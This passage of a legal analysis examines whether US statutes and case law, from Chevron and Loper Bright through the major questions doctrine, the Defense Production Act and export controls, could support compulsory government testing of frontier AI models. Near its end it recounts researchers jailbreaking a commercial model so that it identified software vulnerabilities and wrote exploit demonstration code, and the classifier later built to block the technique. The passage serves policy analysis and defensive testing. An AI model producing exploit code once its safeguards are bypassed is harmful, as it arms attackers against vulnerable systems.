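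The FCC won by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, held that Chevron applied even to ambiguity about the limits of an agency's own authority. He saw no workable line between an agency exceeding its jurisdiction and one misapplying a power it has, because both go beyond what Congress allowed. He wrote that a general power to make rules covers all the matters the agency is charged with administering. He challenged the dissenters to name one case in which a court had found such a power too general to support deference within an agency's field.

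The Commerce Department could easily have adapted this argument. Section 277 is worded much like the FCC's general clause, which allows rules "necessary in the public interest" to carry out the Communications Act. AI testing has been within NIST's field since at least 2022, when Congress authorized the testbeds. Section 272(b) is arguably vague about what the secretary may do. On this view, a court in 2023 would have had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the department, and *Loper Bright* took away the department's route to compulsory testing.

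But in *City of Arlington*, Congress had already required local governments to act within a reasonable time, and the FCC only decided how long that was. Scalia imagined a law with one section forbidding telephone-style carriers to impose unreasonable conditions on access to their facilities, and another letting an agency make rules to carry out the first. The agency could then decide what counted as a carrier or as an unreasonable condition. NIST's law has a section like the second but none like the first, so the department would have had no duty to define. Scalia also warned that an agency could go no further than an ambiguity would "fairly allow".

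Even under Chevron, the Supreme Court did not always defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous phrase. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General had power to make rules for carrying out his functions under the federal drug laws. He used it to declare that prescribing drugs for assisted suicide was not a "legitimate medical purpose". Nobody disputed that the phrase was ambiguous, but the Court refused to defer because his rulemaking powers did not reach that question. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the 2024 opinion overruling Chevron, relied on the case in his 2013 dissent in *City of Arlington*, where he argued that judges must decide for themselves whether Congress gave an agency authority over the particular question.

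*Loper Bright* probably ended the department's outside chance of winning deference. The D.C. Circuit had deferred to the agency in that case after finding only "some question" about Congress's intent, and a sympathetic panel might have found as much in section 272(b). The larger obstacle is the content of NIST's statute, which the decision did not change.

### How courts would read a new AI law

The decision will matter more if Congress makes testing compulsory. A statute might require developers of "frontier models" to give CAISI "reasonable access" before release, without defining either term. Under Chevron, the Commerce Department could have chosen any sensible definition of a frontier model, and the next administration could have chosen another. Now a court would settle the meaning, and the department could not undo the ruling by reinterpreting the law.

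Roberts quoted an earlier decision for the principle that a statute's meaning "is fixed at the time of enactment", which could be awkward for a technology that changes every few months. If a judge decided that Congress had meant a term to cover only models above a certain size, and developers then found ways to build dangerous models below it, the department would need Congress to amend the statute. Under Chevron, the department might have been able to broaden its interpretation of the term itself.

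"Reasonable access" would probably give the department more room, because "reasonable" can signal discretion. The department could choose 30 or 45 days and defend the choice as policy. Judges review such choices leniently, asking mainly whether the agency considered the problem and explained itself. Courts have not settled how to tell a vague term, which they must interpret, from a flexible one, which the agency may apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) suggested that courts might find delegations more readily now that Chevron is gone, which would limit how often agencies lose.

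Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating who defines a statute's key terms. *Loper Bright* cites a nuclear safety law under which companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term by regulation. A court reviewing the definition asks whether the commission stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned sensibly, rather than deciding for itself what the term best means. A similar clause for "frontier model" would let the Commerce Department keep its definition up to date.

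A specific grant like this is safer than a general rulemaking clause because it identifies the subject and the official. A general clause allows rules to carry out the rest of the statute, so its strength depends on what else the statute contains. Section 277 is therefore weak support for AI testing, while the fisheries catch-all was strong enough for Smith because it sits in a law full of duties for fishermen. NIST has a specific grant in an old law on standard barrels. OpenJurist's *15 USC 240* reproduces the clause, which directs NIST's director, with the secretary's approval, to make rules for enforcing six named sections, including what variations to allow. If a cooper challenged one of those rules, a court would not have to look for the authority to issue it in NIST's general purposes. Courts are less likely to find a power in a general clause the more it would cost the companies subject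 to it.

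## Would compulsory AI testing count as a major question?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before they accept an extraordinary claim of executive power. A developer that sued over the sample rule would probably invoke the doctrine, since the government would be claiming new power over a large and politically prominent industry. But the doctrine doesn't bar all ambitious regulation, and a rule that covers a few companies and delays their releases by at most 30 days may be too modest to count as a major question. The justices also disagree about how the doctrine works, as their February 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs showed.

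### From tobacco to student loans

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), one of the leading early cases, the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to regulate tobacco. Nicotine seems to fit the statutory definition of a drug, which includes articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". But the Court noted that the FDA had denied having any power over tobacco from its founding until 1996. The justices ruled against the agency even though they acknowledged that tobacco use caused thousands of premature deaths a year. The vote was five to four, according to the O'Connor Institute's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*. Congress gave the FDA the power nine years later by passing a tobacco law, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v.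 Brown & Williamson*.

The Court returned to the principle several times during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to stop landlords across the country from evicting tenants. It relied on a power to make regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease, wording similar to the "necessary and appropriate" clause in NIST's law. Nearly $50 billion was at stake, and the Court ruled against the CDC.

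In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a vaccine mandate that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued covering 84 million Americans (*National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*). OSHA's statute aims at "safe and healthful working conditions". The Court reasoned that the agency's job was to make workplaces safer, not to protect the public from disease in general, and that it had never adopted a broad public health rule in its half century.

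In the other case, *Biden v. Missouri*, the government won. The Department of Health and Human Services had required vaccines for millions of workers in health care facilities. Its statute let it set safety requirements for those facilities but did not mention vaccines. States commonly required health workers to be vaccinated, and the federal government already required them to take other precautions. Both mandates affected millions of people, so size alone cannot explain the different results. The health department was using its power to set safety rules for institutions that Congress had assigned it to supervise.

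The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion later that year, in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. In its Clean Power Plan of 2015, the agency decided that the best system included moving electricity generation away from coal, at a cost of billions of dollars. The plan never took effect. The Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it three years later, as FindLaw recounts, but the justices still ruled, by six votes to three, that the EPA had exceeded its authority. In a passage reprinted in *Constitutional Law* (Barnett and Blackman, 2022), the Court said that in "certain extraordinary cases" an agency needs more than "a merely plausible textual basis" and must point to "clear congressional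 authorization".

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned an emergency statute that lets the Education Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programs. The Biden administration tried to use it to cancel $430 billion of debt. Government lawyers argued that judges should read emergency laws broadly, because Congress writes them to deal with events it cannot foresee. Six justices disagreed and struck the program down.

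### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, once he has declared a national emergency. Among other things, he may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to set tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He raised the rate on most Chinese goods in steps to 145 percent.

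Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs' legality depended on the statute. On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six justices in the majority on the statute's text. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe the president's powers, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. No previous president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

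The government also argued that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. The majority answered that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the Act, because they raise revenue. That answer is partly specific to taxation, but a developer could still cite it if officials argue that a power to stop a product must include a power to test it.

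Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. That part is therefore a plurality opinion, which shows the views of three justices but does not bind other courts.

The three justices found that the president was claiming an extraordinary power over tariffs. Congress had usually capped the tariffs it let presidents impose, limited how long they could last, or required investigations first. Under the government's reading, a president could escape all those limits by declaring an emergency. The government had put the stakes at $4 trillion in reduced deficits and as much as $15 trillion in international agreements, far more than in any earlier major questions case.

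The plurality also rejected two proposed exceptions. It saw no reason to exempt emergency laws, since the Court had refused to do so in the student loan case and presidents have an incentive to find emergencies. It also rejected an exception for tariffs as a matter of foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. Roberts limited this second point to tariffs, "whatever may be said of other powers". The power to order AI testing for national security reasons might be one of those other powers.

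### What the justices disagreed about

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, without the doctrine. She combined IEEPA's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of transaction they apply to and got 99 possible actions. Apart from the disputed one, none raises revenue. She had dissented in the power plant and student loan cases because she thought the Court was using the doctrine to override the best reading of broad laws. Jackson added that IEEPA's committee reports show that Congress wanted the president to be able to freeze and control foreign property.

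Justice Barrett accepts the doctrine but regards it as part of reading a statute in the ordinary way. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. In the student loan case, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Most people would think that an overnight trip to an amusement park goes beyond that instruction. In her view, even without an explicit grant, other clues can show that Congress intended to hand over a major power, and judges should not adopt a worse reading of a statute just to protect Congress.

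Justice Gorsuch wants a stricter rule, under which an official who claims an extraordinary power must show a clear grant even if an ordinary reading of the words would favor the official. He argues that a mistake in the president's favor is hard to correct, because a president can veto any bill that would take the power back. He traces the rule to old cases about agents and corporations, including one from 1786 about England's Company of Cutlers. The company, which regulated knife makers under an Act of Parliament, had a bylaw that let its officials search members' workshops for bad workmanship. After they seized some forks, the owner sued and won, because Parliament had not expressly given the company power to impose a forfeiture. The sample rule also combines an inspection with a penalty.

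Barrett replied that the judges in the old cases were interpreting statutes, not imposing an extra requirement on lawmakers. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, points out that the disagreement matters in practice because Gorsuch's version gives fairly predictable answers, whereas Barrett's depends on the text, history and scale of each case.

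Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He strongly supports the doctrine but thought IEEPA satisfied it. He looked at whether the power was new, how earlier administrations had read the law, whether the action suited the official's job, and whether the wording was obscure. President Nixon had defended a 10 percent tariff in 1971 under the same words in an earlier statute, and a lower court had upheld it. Kavanaugh argued separately that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all, because Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion there.

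### The sample rule and the three triggers

In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, concludes that at least five justices would not apply the major questions doctrine unless the claimed power is unheralded, transforms the official's role, and has vast economic and political significance. Because his five include Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who may never apply the doctrine, the count is better evidence that small cases fall outside it than that large ones fall within it. Other justices might require less. Kavanaugh treats major significance as the usual trigger, and Gorsuch suggested in 2022 that political significance alone, or billions of dollars in private costs, could be enough.

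A court would probably find the power behind the sample rule unheralded, because NIST has gone more than a century without ordering companies to submit their products for testing. OSHA had gone only half a century without issuing a broad health rule, and that counted against it.

The comparison with the EPA is somewhat unfair to the Commerce Department. Nobody could have tested frontier models for most of the time since NIST's law was enacted, and the law's AI provisions are only a few years old, so the department would not be reviving an old law as the EPA did. But the newer provisions describe voluntary frameworks and testbeds, so the department would have to rely mainly on older, more general clauses. If Congress considered compulsory testing and repeatedly declined to pass it, the department's position would be weaker still, because the Court counted a similar record against the EPA.

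The developer's best argument under the doctrine is that the rule would also transform NIST's role, from helping companies measure things to giving them orders and fining them. The department could reply that the evaluators would run much the same tests as before. Testing AI models is plainly CAISI's field, whereas evictions were far from the CDC's. But even if the tests changed little, the department's reading of the statute would change a lot. If the clause on "all actions necessary and appropriate" allowed fines for AI developers, it is hard to see why it would not allow fines for makers of any other product that NIST studies.

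The rule's economic significance is harder to establish. If the developer whose planned 15 March release would slip by 16 days expected to earn $10 million a day from the model, the rule would postpone $160 million of revenue. Ten such releases a year would bring the total to $1.6 billion. These figures are invented for illustration, and much of the postponed revenue would arrive later. The total would be less than half of one percent of the sum in the student loan case. Gorsuch might still count it as billions, but Notice & Comment calls $2 billion relatively modest in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

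A developer would answer that judges should look at all the power the department claims, not only its first use. The plurality in the tariff case considered both the cost of the existing tariffs and the president's claim that he could impose them at any rate, on any product and for any length of time. If NIST's law allowed a 30-day wait, it would presumably allow a 300-day one. On this reasoning, a court could find vast significance in a rule that costs little.

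### The case for a narrow test

The government's best argument against applying the doctrine is that the sample rule is small. It would apply to only a few developers, most of which already let CAISI test their models, and it would not let the department block a release or dictate how anyone builds a model. It would be nothing like closing coal plants or cancelling the debts of millions of people. If all three triggers are necessary, as Sarinsky believes, a judge could find the rule novel and transformative and still hold that the doctrine doesn't apply.

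*Biden v. Missouri* also helps the government, because it shows that a general safety power can support a requirement Congress never named. But the health department was extending a power it already had over particular facilities, and NIST has no such power over AI developers.

The government could also present the rule as a matter of national security, the main focus of CAISI's tests. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the doctrine does not fit "national security or foreign policy contexts", and he repeated the point in his tariff dissent. Gorsuch's position is narrower. He accepts that the doctrine may apply with less force when the president has some constitutional power of his own over the subject, such as command of the armed forces.

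It is unclear how far an exemption for foreign affairs and defense would reach. The sample rule would regulate what American companies may sell to the American public. Gorsuch pointed out that climate change and COVID-19 also had worldwide effects, yet the Court applied the doctrine to both, so exempting every problem with foreign effects would conflict with earlier decisions. The exemption is also a poor fit for NIST's law, which is mainly about measurement and commerce. Even where Kavanaugh would set the doctrine aside, he would still read the law as Congress wrote it, so NIST might not need a clear grant of power, but it would still need a statute that gives it the power.

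### When the doctrine would decide the case

A footnote by Kavanaugh also matters a good deal for NIST. He wrote that the doctrine is unnecessary if a statute's general words, on an ordinary reading, do not cover the power, because the government's argument has already failed. The doctrine can therefore change the result only when the government would otherwise have won.

The sample rule would probably lose at that earlier stage. Since *Loper Bright*, courts must adopt the best reading of a statute, and the best reading of NIST's statutes does not support the rule. A court could stop there, as Kagan did in the tariff case. If a judge thought section 272(b) unclear, the major questions doctrine would give the developer a second argument, but it would not be the main reason the rule failed. A developer who relied on it heavily would invite an argument about whether 30 days is a major matter.

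The doctrine would matter much more if the government used a law with broad compulsory powers, such as the Defense Production Act or the Export Control Reform Act. The ordinary meaning of such a law might cover a testing order, and the outcome could depend on whether a court required clearer authorization. The opinions in *Learning Resources* suggest how each group of justices might approach the two situations, although none of them has ruled on AI testing.

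| Justices | Sample rule under NIST's law | Testing order under a broad national security law |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Probably fails on an ordinary reading | Ordinary reading, with no extra demand for clarity |
| Barrett | Probably fails as an unnatural reading | Depends on text, history and scale taken together |
| Gorsuch | Fails without a clear grant | Needs a clear grant, perhaps less strictly if the president has power of his own |
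| Roberts | Probably fails on the text | Uncertain, since he left open powers other than tariffs |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Probably fails if the text does not reach it | Ordinary reading, if they accept that the exemption applies |

On these views, six of the nine justices might decide a national security case without the doctrine, because three decline to use it and three would exempt such cases. A developer therefore could not count on the doctrine in a national security case. But the same six disagreed about what IEEPA meant, so the government could still lose under an ordinary reading of the law.

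The result would also depend on the scale of the order. Del Terzo argues that the tariff ruling may not extend easily to laws with more specific grants and conditions, because IEEPA is unusually open-ended and the government was trying to use it for a different kind of power. A short test of a few models, under a law that already lets officials demand information from companies, would be fairly easy to defend. If officials used the same law to require a license for every advanced model, they would be claiming a larger and less familiar power, and the justices who accept the doctrine would have much more reason to apply it.

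## Could a president order testing under defense or emergency laws?

A president could probably use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers answer detailed questions about their models. The 1950 statute lets the president direct and question industry for national defense, and President Biden used it on AI companies in 2023. It would be much harder to find a power in the DPA or in emergency laws to make a developer submit a model for testing and wait for the testers to finish.

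### An executive order needs a law behind it

The leading case on executive orders, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), also involved the Commerce Department. During the Korean War, President Truman believed that an impending steelworkers' strike would endanger the war effort, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

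Justice Hugo Black wrote that President Truman's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Truman's command of the armed forces did not allow him to seize private property in the United States to prevent a strike. Two statutes, including the DPA, did let presidents seize property, but the government admitted that Truman had not met their conditions.

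Judges often assess presidential power using a scale from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. If a president ordered compulsory AI testing without naming a statute, government lawyers would say that Congress had been silent. A developer would answer that Congress had chosen voluntary frameworks and testbeds. Even if the government were right, the president's power would be uncertain, so the government would need a statute, most obviously the DPA.

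### The buying powers in the Defense Production Act

The DPA once had seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four included the power to requisition property and powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and credit. Titles I, III and VII remain. They serve "national defense", which now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection as well as military production. A model that could help someone attack a power grid fits that definition fairly easily.

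Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used this power to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's schedule. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) describe how a president might use these powers on AI developers, either by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met the government's conditions or by ordering the other companies to put different work first. They consider such aggressive use unlikely, partly because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

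A government lawyer might try something smaller, such as a priority contract to buy 30 days of access to an unreleased model. Current regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not provide, and developers do not normally sell access to unfinished models. Bullock and colleagues note that this exception comes from the regulations, not the Act, so a president might be able to remove it. But the contract would only give the government priority over other customers. A ventilator delivered to the government cannot also go to another customer, but a developer can serve the government and the public at the same time, so it could perform the contract and still release its model on the planned day.

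Title III lets the president support industry through loans, purchases and subsidies, and the Trump administration has used it heavily for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Congress provided a $1 billion fund in 2025 and that the administration announced $42 million from it in October 2026 for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The government could attach testing conditions to similar payments for AI companies, but a developer could turn down the money.

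Section 708, one of the general provisions in Title VII, lets companies make voluntary agreements that help national defense. If the president approves an agreement, the companies have a defense against antitrust suits for carrying it out. Rival developers could use section 708 to agree on common safety tests, or even on a pause in training, but it does not force any of them to join. The power to compel companies under Title VII comes from section 705.

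### The power to demand information

Section 705, listed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" without first declaring an emergency. The president may require any person to keep records and file reports, and may also take sworn testimony and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

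If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Section 706 lets the government ask a court to stop a violation or enforce compliance.

In 2012 President Obama's Executive Order 13603 delegated the power in section 705 to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses the power to survey industries that matter to defense. In November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to a notice on Newsroom America.

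Section 705 therefore delegates to the department that contains CAISI the authority to make investigative demands on private companies. NIST's statutes do not grant this authority, but Section 705 does so in a way that satisfies the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that the law authorize such demands.

The president may use this power only to obtain information that is, in his discretion, "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the DPA itself. Since *Loper Bright*, the words "in his discretion" would give the president some latitude, but a court would decide how much. An authorized official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and officials must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish its information unless the president finds that secrecy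 would harm national defense, so CAISI could not freely publish test results obtained this way.

### What Biden's order required

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

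The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, how they trained these models and kept them secure, who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the models had performed in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The order did not name a section of the DPA, but its wording closely follows section 705. Commerce officials announced that the reporting would begin by 29 January 2024. As of that July, Bullock and colleagues could find no published rule or notice setting out the details.

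In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they had trained a model above the threshold, planned to do so within six months, or were acquiring a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule required a developer to submit a model to the government for testing. NIST was to write guidance for red-teaming, but the companies would run the tests and report what they found and how they had responded. Officials could not have checked the results by running the tests themselves unless the developer gave them access to the model under a voluntary agreement.

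Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups argued that the reporting requirement was illegal, but nobody had sued over it by July 2024. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its rule, so no court decided the question. The revocation left Obama's delegation to the Commerce Department in place, so the department could apparently send AI developers another compulsory questionnaire without a new statute or executive order.

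### Questions about a model and access to it

Bullock and colleagues reviewed 15 existing powers that might help the government oversee frontier AI. In short, they concluded that those powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, model creation and model distribution. But they put the Defense Production Act first among the 15 and thought the main legal objections to Biden's reporting requirement were weak.

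One objection was that the DPA exists to increase production, not to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining. They also noted that the bureau's 2018 study of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain included more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity spending. The other objection was that AI is not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one.

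They were more troubled by how unusual the requirement was. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden's reports had no end date. The department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he also objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American business owners. His objection carries less weight now, because in 2003 Congress added a sentence expressly allowing studies of the industrial base.

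In *Kicking the Tires*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) responded to news that the Trump administration might create a review system giving the government "first access" to powerful models. They found no clear legal basis for making such reviews compulsory. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the DPA, and its power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains. In their view, forcing a developer to disclose a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the Act.

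They wrote that Biden had used the DPA "to require AI model testing", but his order was a precedent for requiring reports, not for the review system. With that correction, the two analyses are compatible. Bullock and colleagues defended a demand for information about models, while Ball and Frazier doubted that the government could demand the models themselves.

The best reply to Ball and Frazier is that section 705 lets the president inspect property. An unreleased model is its developer's property, and running tests on it is arguably a way of inspecting it. Ball and Frazier acknowledged the power to inspect property but did not consider whether a model might count. Their argument from the purpose of Title VII still has force, because the inspection has to help officials administer the DPA, and a test of whether a model can break into hospital computers has only a loose connection to federal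 contracts and subsidies. The government could answer that it cannot judge the industrial base without knowing what the most important products can do. A court could reasonably decide either way.

Ball and Frazier also argued that the government does not need to compel testing. Leading developers already let CAISI test their models and might agree to do so two or three weeks before a general release. If CAISI found a serious hacking threat, it could warn the federal cybersecurity agency, which might be able to use an emergency fund to help local governments and companies repair their systems. Developers would have reason to cooperate because a company that skipped testing shortly before a wave of attacks would take much of the blame.

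The plan for using test results is persuasive, but it depends on developers' consent, which Ball and Frazier called the biggest "if" in their proposal. A company that cares little about its reputation in Washington, or is racing a rival, could decline, and the sample rule is meant for exactly that kind of company.

### The sample rule under section 705

If the Commerce Department reissued the sample rule, citing section 705, and applied it to the developer planning a 15 March release, it could probably demand a report on the model's training, security and test results. If the developer had refused to work with CAISI, the department could show fairly easily that the government lacked this information. If CAISI had already tested the model under an agreement, a second, compulsory inspection would be harder to justify.

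The department would have a weaker case for demanding the model itself, though it might win. Even then, the developer could release the model on 15 March, because section 705 lets officials inspect property but does not make the owner keep it off the market until they finish. A judge would have little reason to block the release under section 706 unless the release itself broke the law. Testing could continue afterward, but the department would lose the main benefit of the sample rule, which is time to find a danger before the public gets the model.

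The department could not impose its own fine either. It would have to persuade prosecutors to bring a criminal case, and they would have to prove that the refusal was willful. The maximum fine under Section 705 is $10,000. The developer in the earlier illustration, which expected to earn $10 million a day, would bring in that much in less than two minutes. Its executives would probably worry more about prison or contempt of court.

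### The emergency laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 provide weaker authority for requiring tests. The emergency powers act, which the Supreme Court refused to extend to tariffs in *Learning Resources*, mainly lets the president control dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It might help the government restrict a foreign customer's use of an American model, but a rule requiring tests of a model that an American company plans to sell to Americans has no obvious foreign element.

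Section 606(c) of the Communications Act allows the president to seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency, and those devices might include computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues thought it unlikely that a president would use this power to license AI. The power also doesn't suit the sample rule, because CAISI would learn nothing about a model by having its data center switched off. Ball and Frazier briefly dismissed both laws, because using them for a review system would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject.

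### A law that keeps expiring

In early December 2026 the DPA was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always given the Act an end date. A defense bill in December 2025 extended it from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The president signed the next extension on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending law, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. That law moved the expiry date to 11 December.

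Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it also let the Act lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the fall of 2025. Section 705 is not among the few sections that never expire, such as the one on voluntary agreements. The text of section 705 extends its power for two years after the Act ends, but a note in the U.S. Code points to the general expiry date. A developer that received a demand during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for ignoring it.

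A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000 and limit the Title I contract powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense, but that provision does not require developers to submit their models.

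### What Trump's June 2026 order left open

Trump could have tried to use the DPA in Executive Order 14409, which he signed four weeks after Ball and Frazier's article, but he chose a voluntary framework. The text in the Federal Register cites only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and does not name a statute. An order can direct enforcement when Congress has already acted. The section on crime, for example, tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal laws that bind everybody.

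The section on frontier models gives CAISI no role of its own. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order names several officials he must consult on that decision, and NIST's director is not among them. NIST's director takes part only on the Commerce Secretary's behalf, when other agencies consult the department about the process as a whole.

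The definition in Trump's order depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's set a threshold for the computing used to train it, which a dangerous model could have fallen below if it was trained very efficiently. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers cannot tell for themselves whether a model qualifies under Trump's definition, so the framework lets them ask the government while they are still building it.

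The framework gives the government 30 days of access before release to trusted partners, whom the government can help choose. The sample rule would require access 30 days before public release. A developer that joined the framework might therefore give the government access earlier than the sample rule would require. The framework dates from August 2026 and has not been published.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. It stops officials from treating the voluntary framework as a source of power, but not from using powers they already have under other laws. A later clause preserves all the authority that agencies have by law. Another denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking its terms.

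If the Commerce Department sent a section 705 demand to an AI developer, the developer could cite the disclaimer as a sign of what the administration wanted, but its legal defense would have to come from the DPA. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used one of its existing powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

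## Did the 2026 export controls on Anthropic show that no new statute is needed?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without a new law, a public rule or a court order. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which it licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology. ECRA does not give the department all the power it needs over AI developers, because it covers only exports. The department could forbid only foreigners' access to the models, and even that use of the Act was legally doubtful. American customers lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign.

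### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

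Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

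Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific details of their concern. Lutnick also warned of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

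Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. In the letter granting this permission, he wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

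By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers, to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The two provisions in the letter

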